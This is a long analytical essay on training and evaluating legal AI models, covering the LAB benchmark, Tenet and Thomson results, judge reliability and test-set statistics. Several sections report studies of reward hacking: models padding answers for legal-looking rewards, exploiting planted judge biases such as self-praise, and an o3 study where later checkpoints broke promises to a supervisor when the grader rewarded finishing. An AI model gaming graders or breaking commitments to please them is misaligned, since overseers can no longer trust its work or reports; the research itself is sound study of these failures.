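Going from 25% to just over 30% means completing about six more tasks out of 120, if Harvey used the same held-out set, and that could easily be chance. The test conditions may also differ. Vals AI averages the verdicts of two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and uses its own improvements to the harness. The news report of Harvey's result does not specify the judges, harness or test set. Kimi K3's score rose by about two points between versions of the Vals AI test without further training, so a difference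 in conditions could account for a good part of a five-point gain.

Other American open models start much lower. Reflection's Beam, with 501 billion parameters, scored 4.58% on the same leaderboard, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 3.75%. Training could raise such models' scores much more, but the bigger increase would not show a larger gain in legal skill. Beam spent about two minutes on each task and Nemotron about three, while Muse Spark Open spent almost four hours. Any training that made Beam or Nemotron keep reading and check its work would probably raise its score, whether or not the training tasks were about law. Comparing criterion pass rates between runs that read a similar number of documents would help separate persistence from better analysis.

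### Thomson: training broadly to avoid forgetting

Harvey's published tests of Tenet are nearly all about law, so they cannot show whether the model became worse at programming or mathematics. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training "forgetting", and Chen, Parker and colleagues examined it directly in *Thomson*. They work mainly at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, and trained two open Qwen models for professional work in those fields.

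Tenet's training adjusted a small correction to the model, using one kind of assignment. Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's weights and used a much broader mixture of data. Before reinforcement learning, they continued the basic training on filtered, rephrased and deduplicated text. They chose the proportions of each kind of data with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier mixtures to predict which one to try next. During training, they used a small set of general tests to detect lost abilities. They aimed to preserve what the model could already do (stability) while leaving it able to learn (plasticity).

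The table shows some of their results. The large model is based on Qwen3.5-397B and the small one on Qwen3.6-35B.

| Score before → after | Thomson-1.0-Large | Thomson-1.0-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tests, average | 73.3 → 78.4 | 72.7 → 75.2 |
| LAB | 70.6 → 85.7 | 69.5 → 73.4 |
| LegalBench | 78.8 → 82.3 | 80.3 → 79.9 |
| General agent tasks | 85.5 → 89.1 | 80.3 → 85.8 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 → 91.4 | 85.6 → 86.1 |
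| Writing | 77.9 → 80.3 | 79.5 → 81.0 |
| Long documents | 53.0 → 75.3 | 73.8 → 74.1 |
| Factuality | 76.2 → 73.7 | 58.8 → 61.1 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 → 94.0 | 87.5 → 86.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 → 39.9 | 39.8 → 37.4 |

Chen and colleagues say that their method unexpectedly improved abilities outside its main focus. The gains in writing and instruction following partly support this. Gains on general agent tasks are weaker evidence because training models to use tools was one of the project's stated aims.

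The large model's average over the nine general tests rose by 3.2 points, but about three quarters of that gain comes from the test on long documents. Its starting score of 53.0 on that test seems abnormally low. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8, and Snowdon, a version of the large Qwen model that the company and Imperial College London had retrained to change its values, scored 74.6. Training may have repaired a specific fault in how the large model handled long inputs. Without this test, its average gain is about 0.9 points, close to the small model's gain of 0.6 points over all nine.

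That is still a good result, because specialised training often makes a model worse elsewhere. But coding declined in both models, so the claim that the method almost completely eliminates forgetting is too strong for that skill. A law firm may not care about programming itself, but an agent that writes scripts to analyse spreadsheets would use it. The large model also lost 6.4 points on a robustness test.

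Snowdon's results also suggest that one legal benchmark may be a poor substitute for another. It scored four points higher than the original Qwen model on LegalBench but more than 14 points lower on LAB. Thomson-1.0-Small improved on LAB but dropped slightly on LegalBench. Tenet's large gain on LAB, with no clear change on LegalBench, fits this pattern. Sorting a clause into the right category and preparing a report from a folder of documents are different enough that training can improve one without the other.

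### From benchmark tasks to client matters

Tenet would probably also be somewhat better than Kimi K3 at preparing first drafts for a real firm, given its gains on APEX Agents and Redline Bench. The size of the improvement is hard to predict because LAB folders are complete, while clients often forget to send the most important amendment. A junior lawyer who notices that a contract refers to a missing schedule will ask for it, but an agent that has learned to finish every assignment from the files provided may write a confident report without it, or may mention the gap and continue.

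Real clients also change their instructions. A buyer may decide halfway through a deal that closing by Friday matters more than the price, which changes what risks belong on the first page. Redline Bench tests responses to the other side of a negotiation, but the lawyer's own client does not change its mind in a LAB assignment.

The closest evidence from human readers comes from Chen and colleagues, who had experts compare Thomson-1.0-Large's answers with those of five commercial models. In legal comparisons, the experts preferred Thomson's answer between 54% and 64% of the time, depending on the other model. This is encouraging for the finished product, but measuring what the training contributed would require a comparison with the original Qwen model.

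A firm could measure Tenet's value more directly with matters it has already closed, on its own servers. Kimi K3 and Tenet would each prepare the same documents in the same harness, and partners would correct the drafts until they were fit to send, without knowing which model wrote each one. The firm would then compare how long the partners took and how many serious errors they found. It could also remove an important document from some folders to see whether either model requests it.

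## Higher rewards without better legal work

A model can earn a higher reward while its work stays the same or gets worse. The clearest legal example comes from an experiment designed to cause this. Experiments in medicine and science suggest it can also happen by accident with rubrics like those developers of legal models now use.

### Rewarding the look of legal writing

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward that measures only how legal an answer looks:

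$$R = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

The three terms stand for the number of citations, legal terms and words. Each is measured in standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, up to a maximum of three. The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The model was instructed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether it did so or whether the answer was right.

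The researchers then tested the model on 320 other questions from the same tasks. A response with no final answer counts as wrong, so accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when answering | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |

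The untrained model answered 288 questions and got 160 right. The trained model answered about 35 and got 23 right. If the trained model had matched the untrained model's accuracy of 0.556 on the questions it answered, its overall accuracy would still have fallen to 0.061, so the missing answers account for the whole decline.

The rise in accuracy on answered questions from 55.6% to 65.7% does not show that the model got better at law. The trained model gave only 35 answers, so its true accuracy could be between 49% and 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five of them. The untrained model was also barely more accurate than a coin toss, so it had little measurable skill that training could reduce.

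### Why the answers disappeared

Sahoo and Shenk argue that never answering is the best strategy under any reward of this kind that does not penalise it, but their proof supports a weaker claim. It assumes that a model can write equally long and ornate text with or without a final answer, so both versions earn the same reward. Never answering scores higher in the proof only because some of the responses that do answer are short. Before training, for example, the model's whole response to one question about a consumer contract was "Answer: Yes". That was correct, but a response like this scores about −1.1, while the average late in training was about +1.0.

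The reward gave no special credit for an answer, and a limit on length caused answers to be lost. The model could write at most 256 tokens, roughly 190 words of this kind of text, but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words. By the second half of training, the average response had 250 tokens. The answer was supposed to come last, so a response cut off at the limit lost it. The answer line also earned less reward than other text of the same length could. By the paper's figures, any two additional words add about 0.009 to the reward, but a two-word Latin phrase also counts as a legal term.

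The paper's title calls this "strategic abstention", but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or just reached the length limit before answering. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would settle this. If it then answered, the problem would be mainly one of length, though the reward would still be at fault because it drove the model to use up the available space.

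They suggest putting the answer first, capping the length reward below the limit, and either penalising missing answers or rewarding correct ones. Their own measure of correctness gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. With this as the reward, a model that is right 55.6% of the time would gain an average of only 0.11 by answering. On a task about a clause in loan agreements, the untrained model was right about one time in five, so it would do better by not answering. A client may prefer no answer from a model that is usually wrong, but this reward would not teach the model the task unless training also reinforced the occasional right answer.

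### The disputed citation figure

The conference abstract by Sahoo and Shenk stated that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were "structurally implausible hallucinations". The full paper of October 2026 drops this claim. For each response, a program calculated the share of citations with a plausible form, such as a volume number and year that could exist. A response with no recognisable citation scored zero. The average over 84 responses was 0.107, and the 89.3% figure is one minus this average. The figure would be the same if nine responses had only plausible citations and the other 75 had none.

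In the fuller results, the program found 12 case names in those responses, and all 12 passed the check, so a reward for plausible-looking citations would have accepted them all. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*, shortened because the program keeps only one word of each party's name. Nobody has checked the names against a database, so the share of invented cases is unknown.

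A second safeguard also failed. The researchers had designed a score to detect when a model was becoming more lawyerly in style but not more accurate. The score depended almost entirely on response length, which the reward also increased, so it rose to near its maximum for almost every response and stopped distinguishing between them.

### What this means for answer keys

The training used questions from LegalBench, but the reward did not depend on LegalBench's answers. The experiment is therefore not evidence against training on a benchmark's answer key. If the reward had required an exact match with the label, a long essay with no answer would have received no reward.

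Some rewards add points for surface features to a score based on an answer key. LexPam's keyword bonus was too small to make up for a wrong sum. LABPO's test with repeated citations showed that even a sensible extra check can produce padding. Sahoo and Shenk's reward is an extreme version because it scores only surface features.

Few developers would choose such a reward on purpose. But an LLM judge may give higher scores to long, confident answers full of citations even if no one instructed it to, and a reward based on those scores would then favor some of the same features.

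### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers but had no influence on the training.

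Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models on the panel rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
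| New credits that were wrong, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's scores rose together, and the share of wrong credits did not trend upward.

The increase from 39% to 65% is a little less alarming than it looks, because the share of new credits that are wrong can rise without the model exploiting the judge more often. Suppose that early in training, 61 of 100 new credits are genuine and 39 are wrong. If the model later runs out of easy improvements and gains only 21 genuine credits and another 39 wrong ones, the wrong share rises to 65%.

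HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, gives better evidence of harm. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Someone who watched only the weak judge's reward would have kept training long after the model started getting worse.

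Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits into three groups of similar size. The same mistakes could easily happen with LAB's Crestview task:

- The judge accepts part of a criterion. A report mentions that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive but does not recommend a waiver, and the judge passes a criterion that requires both.
- The judge fills in something that the report leaves unsaid. The report lists a bank loan among the contracts, and the judge infers a warning about early repayment.
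- The judge accepts a related point. The report says that a contract restricts assignment to third parties, and the judge counts this as finding a change-of-control clause.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same.

These results are relevant to Baseten's LAB training because its judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was about as accurate in Applied Compute's test (82%) as the weak judge was in medicine. The comparison is rough because the tasks and reference judges differed. If Haiku errs mostly by rejecting sound work, a model has little to exploit, but if it errs mostly by accepting vague work, some of Baseten's gain may not have been real.

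*Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, supports this distinction. In one study, a model still learned mathematics well when the reward was reversed on a random 40% of questions, an error it could not learn to cause. It scored 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. In another study, the grader wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model could learn to trigger this error by writing the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader.

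### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect judge would still apply the rubric as written. To test whether following the rubric was enough, Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong models to compare answers without it. Judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric but the original model when they didn't, even though the strong judge had supervised the training.

After training, the model's answers were more complete and met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but judges without the rubric rated them lower on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. Gains on the presence criteria went together with longer answers that made more claims. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, but it is plausible that the extra claims raised the scores, because each one is another chance to meet a criterion and no criterion in their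 data subtracted points.

This does not prove that the original answers were better. The judges without a rubric were also language models and may be biased. Such a judge can rate a long answer as irrelevant if it fails to identify which details matter. A partner may need a paragraph about notice periods that a general reader would cut. The disagreement is a good reason to have lawyers compare the two sets of answers, and it shows that a rising rubric score is not enough to show better legal work.

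The remedy depends on whether the fault lies with the judge or the criteria. A better judge will help if the current one passes a report that never mentions the Pinnacle licence, but it won't change the score of a report that includes an invented second licence if no criterion covers that error.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Ordinary judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one known preference at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

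$$R = J + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was either certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout. The researchers tried each one on a set of instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, for a total of eight combinations.

In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The table shows how the resulting models performed on a test close to their training. Blank cells mark combinations in which the model did not exploit the bonus.

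| Training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

Every bonus removed some or all of the benefit of training, and the self-praise bonus left the model well below where it had started on both tests. The bonus was as large as the score at which the researchers counted a task as completed. Real preferences are usually weaker, so these losses are not an estimate of what happens with a normal judge. The experiment does show that a small model can find a preference that nobody has told it about.

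The models learned some preferences much sooner than others. On the instruction tasks, the favoured words became dominant around step 116, and self-praise did at step 478. Wang and colleagues link this to how often each feature appeared in good answers early on. In the first 60 steps, the odds of seeing the favoured words were slightly higher in successful answers than in failed ones (an odds ratio of 1.09). For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53. Six runs are too few to be sure, but the same pattern held on HealthBench.

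This fits a more general account of how traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses GRPO on a simplified model in which a trait doesn't affect the reward but tends to accompany good actions. The trait still becomes more common, and a trait that tends to accompany bad actions becomes rarer.

Suppose a model writes eight memos about the Crestview deal. Four have a colour-coded risk table and score 0.80, and the other four have no table and score 0.70. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the memos with a table an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes risk tables more likely, even if no criterion mentions them and those four memos scored higher because they covered more contracts. If the judge also tends to give higher scores to memos with tables, the model starts to exploit that bias sooner.

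When a model judges legal work, its most dangerous preferences are the ones that look like good practice. A preference for long lists of authorities could do much more harm than a preference for jokes, because good briefs often contain such lists for training to reinforce, while good memos rarely contain jokes.

### Which legal criteria penalise errors

Most of the legal rewards described so far give credit for including the right things. They differ in what they do about false or unnecessary statements:

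| Reward | What earns credit | What loses credit |
|---|---|---|
| LAB rubrics, as Applied Compute used them | Facts, figures and recommendations | No separate penalty for invented facts |
| Tenet | LAB-style criteria and solved issues | Slightly, longer documents |
| Korean issue trees | Issues covered and decided as the court did | Nothing for extra issues |
| ChJGBench's article score | Articles the court cited | Articles the court did not cite |
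| Thai legal judge | Points in the reference answer | Contradicting the reference answer |

ChJGBench can count every article outside the court's list as an error because that list is short. The same rule would not work for a takeover report, which may contain hundreds of true statements that no rubric lists.

Criteria that require exact facts do discourage some false claims. If a criterion requires the correct total exposure under Crestview's contracts, a report with an invented total fails it. This may be why GLM-5.1 invented fewer facts after Applied Compute's training. But a report could give the correct total and then falsely claim that the seller has already obtained every consent. Unless some criterion covers the consents, the false claim doesn't lower the report's score, although it could harm the buyer more than a missing figure would.

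Rubrics can include negative criteria, which describe something a report should not do. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula in which avoiding such a fault earns the same kind of credit as meeting an ordinary criterion. Suppose one Crestview report meets 50 of the 57 criteria and contains no false statements, while another meets 52 but makes three serious false claims. The second wins under the ordinary rubric, by 0.91 to 0.88. If the rubric also has ten negative criteria of equal weight and the false claims violate three of them, the scores become

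$$\frac{50+10}{67} \approx 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{52+7}{67} \approx 0.88,$$

and the accurate report wins.

This only works if the rubric's author has anticipated the errors. An author can predict that a careless reader will confuse assignment with change of control, but not that a model will invent a letter from the Pinnacle licensor. A general criterion, such as "every factual statement has support in the documents", would cover both, but the judge would have to check the whole report against all 19 documents to apply it. That takes far more work than looking for one fact and makes mistakes more likely.

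Heavy penalties can also bring back the problem of missing answers. Under this formula with equal weights, a report scores higher than a blank page only if it meets more positive criteria than it violates negative ones. If an invented authority counts ten times as much as an ordinary criterion, a report that meets 20 criteria and invents three authorities scores lower than a blank page. A partner might agree with that ranking, but a model that often invents authorities could learn to write almost nothing unless the reward also penalises unfinished work.

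### When the same judge trains and tests

Running the final test on new tasks does not remove the judge's preferences from the score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge's scores kept rising on test questions outside the training data, while the panel's scores levelled off.

GPT-5.4-mini graded both the training and the test in the Stanford project on LAB. The 27-point gain is probably too large to come only from the judge's mistakes, especially as the model had to produce documents it had previously failed to complete well. But we can't tell from that score whether the real gain was 27 points or 20. The students could check this by having a different judge regrade the reports, which would require no retraining and about as many rulings as a single evaluation.

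A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model. The original model scored 10.3, and a model trained with the ordinary judge scored 8.5. The self-praising model's Arena-Hard score therefore did not reveal its eight-point loss in instruction following. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

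Panels have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together carry only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation $\rho$, the number of effective votes among $n$ judges is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If nine judges amount to two effective votes, the correlation between them is about 0.44, and a panel of three with the same correlation has about 1.6 effective votes. So the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used is a better reference than any single member, but not three times better. Its members matched human graders about as closely as human graders match one another. For legal work, asking lawyers to grade a small random sample would add more independent information than a fourth language model.

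### How far better judges and penalties help

A developer could reply that these failures come from cheap judges and carelessly written rubrics, and that both are getting better. The evidence supports much of this for judges. The strong judge wrongly gave credit far less often than the weak one, and the inexpensive GPT-5 Mini did well in Applied Compute's comparison of judges. So a law firm can avoid the worst of these problems without using the most expensive judge.

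But a judge's accuracy on a fixed sample of answers can overstate how well it will do in training, because the model's mistakes may become harder to spot as it learns. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Using a large model as the judge does not reliably prevent errors either. In another study, meaningless openers such as "Thought process:" fooled Llama-3-70B about 81% of the time and GPT-4o about 15%. A developer should therefore test the judge again during training, on the model's latest answers.

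Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria during training, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal what the rubric omits because it uses answers written with the rubric as the target.

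There is much less evidence for negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows for them, but every criterion in their data was positive, so their results show the harm of omitting penalties, but not the benefit of adding them. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a penalty of 0.5 for a missing answer would be enough to restore the answers, but they did not train a model with one. Negative criteria are still worth including in legal rubrics, because the harm they target is real and lawyers already know many of the common errors. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model on LAB, one with negative criteria and one without, and have lawyers count the false statements in each copy's reports.

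### Learning to please the grader

All of these models could have exploited their reward without knowing that a grader existed. But a model could also learn to think about what the grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking, to distinguish it from reward hacking. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a program controlling a boat in a video game went in circles to collect points, without any concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might refuse to cheat on a test only because it expects the grader to notice, a reason that disappears when nobody is checking.

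Ordinary test scores cannot distinguish such a model from one whose goal is to do what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If only the leadership's wishes affect the model's behavior, the first copy should keep the promise more often than the second.

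Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version mostly did what it predicted the grader would reward, in both directions, and its written reasoning often included this explanation. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to favor the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, by amounts that varied between tasks. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

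This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but weaker evidence about models in general. The promise experiment compares two points in one training run, using versions without the safety training that a released model receives. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result suggests that this depends on how a developer trains the model, though one failed replication cannot show which difference mattered.

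Variety in the training tasks may be one of the causes. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In LAB, knowing how courts define a market helps with antitrust tasks, but guessing what a rubric will check helps in all 24 practice areas. The more areas the training covers, the more often guessing the rubric earns reward compared with knowledge of a single area. If that is right, broad training, the usual remedy for learning one narrow trick, could encourage models to guess rubrics.

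So far this is a hypothesis from a toy model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint project with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The method is meant to replace qualitative arguments like the one about LAB with measurements, so that developers can change whatever is causing the trait.

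None of these studies tested a legal model, and a model breaking promises to its supervisor is not a law firm's most immediate concern. But reward-seeking could also affect ordinary legal work. An agent that notices a missing amendment may reason that no rubric would require a document that isn't in the folder, and finish the report without mentioning that the amendment is missing.

Harvey has Tenet's weights and could test for this with the same method. It could fine-tune one copy on documents stating that legal graders reward long lists of possible risks while clients want only the risks that affect the price, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies would then write reports for the same deals. If each copy wrote lists of the length its documents said graders reward, and not the length they said clients want, Harvey would know that Tenet's good scores depend partly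 on its predictions of what graders reward.

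## What a held-out test set protects

Harvey released about 1,250 LAB tasks with their rubrics and kept another 120 private. Developers can train freely on the public tasks, while the private ones test whether a model can handle documents and rubrics it has never seen. This protects well against memorised answers. But with only 120 private tasks, chance can change how models rank, and these tasks have the same authors and style as the public ones.

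### Scoring and repairing the private set

Vals AI runs models on the private set without internet access. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each submission separately, and the score is the average of their all-pass rates. If one judge passed 34 of the 120 tasks and the other passed 31, the score would be 65/240, or 27.08%. Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08% on November 19, 2026. Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open followed with 25.00% each, and GPT-6.2 Astra came twelfth with 16.25%.

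If the judges disagree on a task, it earns half a pass, which limits the effect of one judge's quirks. Mistakes that both judges make still count in full.

The current version, 1.1, fixes faults in the test. Harvey removed the 17 unsolvable criteria and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Judges can now read the comments a model leaves in a Word file. Vals AI separately fixed a bug that hid tracked changes from the judges. If a criterion required a model to delete a cap on a supplier's liability, a judge who could not see the tracked changes could not tell whether the model had deleted the cap or the contract had never contained one.

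Faults like these are harder to find in a secret test. Anyone can inspect a public task and report that its rubric requires something the documents don't contain, but only Harvey and the testers it trusts can do so for a private one. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, object that permanently secret tests lack transparency and reproducibility. A law firm that sees a score of 27% cannot inspect the failed tasks to judge whether those failures would matter in its own practice.

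### Same tasks, different scores

Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, uses the same 120 tasks under different rules. In its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 act as judges. The company also checks each report against the task's documents. A report with a material hallucination (a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance) scores zero, even if it meets every criterion.

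| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The two GPT models score about the same on both boards, while the top three lose roughly half their score and fall behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The hallucination check probably explains much of this, but not all of it. The check can only lower a score, yet Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher under Artificial Analysis's rules despite hallucinating often. Differences in harness, judges and settings, or chance, could explain that higher score.

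The check penalizes material hallucinations, which LAB's own rubrics do not. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the top 15 models, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. A developer who trained on the criteria alone would get no warning of the hallucinations.

Scores for Kimi K3, the base model for Tenet, vary widely between testers. It scored 10.8% on Vals AI's first version of the test and 12.92% on the second. According to Kimi, its developer's website, it scored 26.7% on Artificial Analysis's first version. Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) explains that this version used the company's own harness, left out Harvey's tools for producing documents, required exact filenames and relied on a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tenet scored 19.7% in Harvey's own run, and comparing that with the 26.7% would suggest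 that two months of training had made Kimi K3 worse.

Harvey took its baseline scores from Vals AI because Vals AI's method is closer to Harvey's internal one. That was sensible and avoids the worst mismatch, but one tester's score should not stand in for another's when the difference being measured is only a few points.

### What chance can do with 120 tasks

A score of 27% on 120 tasks has a standard error of

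$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{120}} \approx 0.041,$$

or about four points. This treats the tasks as a random sample of the tasks that Harvey could have written. With a different 120, the same model might well have scored 23% or 31%.

The top two models are 2.08 points apart, or two and a half tasks. If the errors in their scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points, so the test cannot show which model is better. By the same calculation, it cannot show whether Gemini 4 Argon is better than any of the next ten models. Cost may be a better basis for choosing among them. Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open have the same score, but one costs $0.12 per task and the other $13.63.

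Confirming a two-point lead would take about 3,400 tasks. One run would cost about $36,000 at Gemini 4 Argon's price of $10.55 per task, and someone would have to write and check nearly 3,300 more tasks. Comparing models task by task would require fewer tasks, because some are hard for every model, but that isn't possible with the published averages.

The rise from 10.8% to 19.7% that Fireworks reports for Tenet is on firmer ground. Its standard error is

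$$\sqrt{\frac{0.197 \times 0.803 + 0.108 \times 0.892}{120}} \approx 0.046,$$

which makes the gain about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 5% threshold. The two models attempted the same tasks, however, so the paired test used earlier for SARA is more appropriate. With about 24 passes against 13, the result clears the threshold if the models had different outcomes on no more than 31 tasks. They could differ on 37 at most, and only if they had no passes in common. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole gain, although this calculation does not cover the differences between the two runs.

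### Choosing the best checkpoint

Choosing among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) by their test scores inflates the winner's score, as with the twenty models on the trademark test. The amount of inflation depends on how many checkpoints there are and how similar their errors are.

Suppose every checkpoint would pass 20% of LAB tasks in the long run. On 120 tasks, each score has a standard error of 3.65 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected score of the best of $m$ checkpoints is

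$$0.20 + 0.0365\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_m.$$

Here $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the checkpoints' errors. The value of $e_m$ is 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Checkpoints compared | Best score, independent errors | Best score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 22.1% |
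| 20 | 26.8% | 23.4% |
| 100 | 29.2% | 24.6% |

Checkpoints from one training run tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the last column is more realistic, though 0.75 is only a guess. With 100 unrelated models, selection alone would produce a gain as large as Tenet's.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and test it on another. Nguyen and Reilly did this in their Stanford project, noting that gains on the development set alone would not show that a model generalises. Harvey does not say which tasks it used to choose Tenet's final version. If none of them were among the 120 private tasks, selection did not inflate the result.

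Leaderboards have a milder form of the problem. The top model on a long list probably got there through both ability and luck, so its score would be more likely to fall than rise on new tasks.

### How often a test can be reused

Reuse does more damage when each new attempt depends on earlier scores. Take a hidden test of 120 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers and sees each score. They reverse every set that scored below half, then answer each question by majority vote. Each set is now slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the small advantages add up. The vote gets about

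$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100}{\pi \times 120}}\right) \approx 77\%$$

of the questions right, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. On new questions it would get 50%.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), and their defence is to reveal less. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the best earlier one by a fixed margin, and it rounds the score it shows. A small lucky gain then tells the developer nothing. They prove that the best score displayed stays close to the best true score, even if developers adapt to everything they see. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error is at most of the order of

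$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a procedure for a developer's own test set. A program compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it reports only the training score. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The developer can then query the program a very large number of times, provided that few queries expose overfitting.

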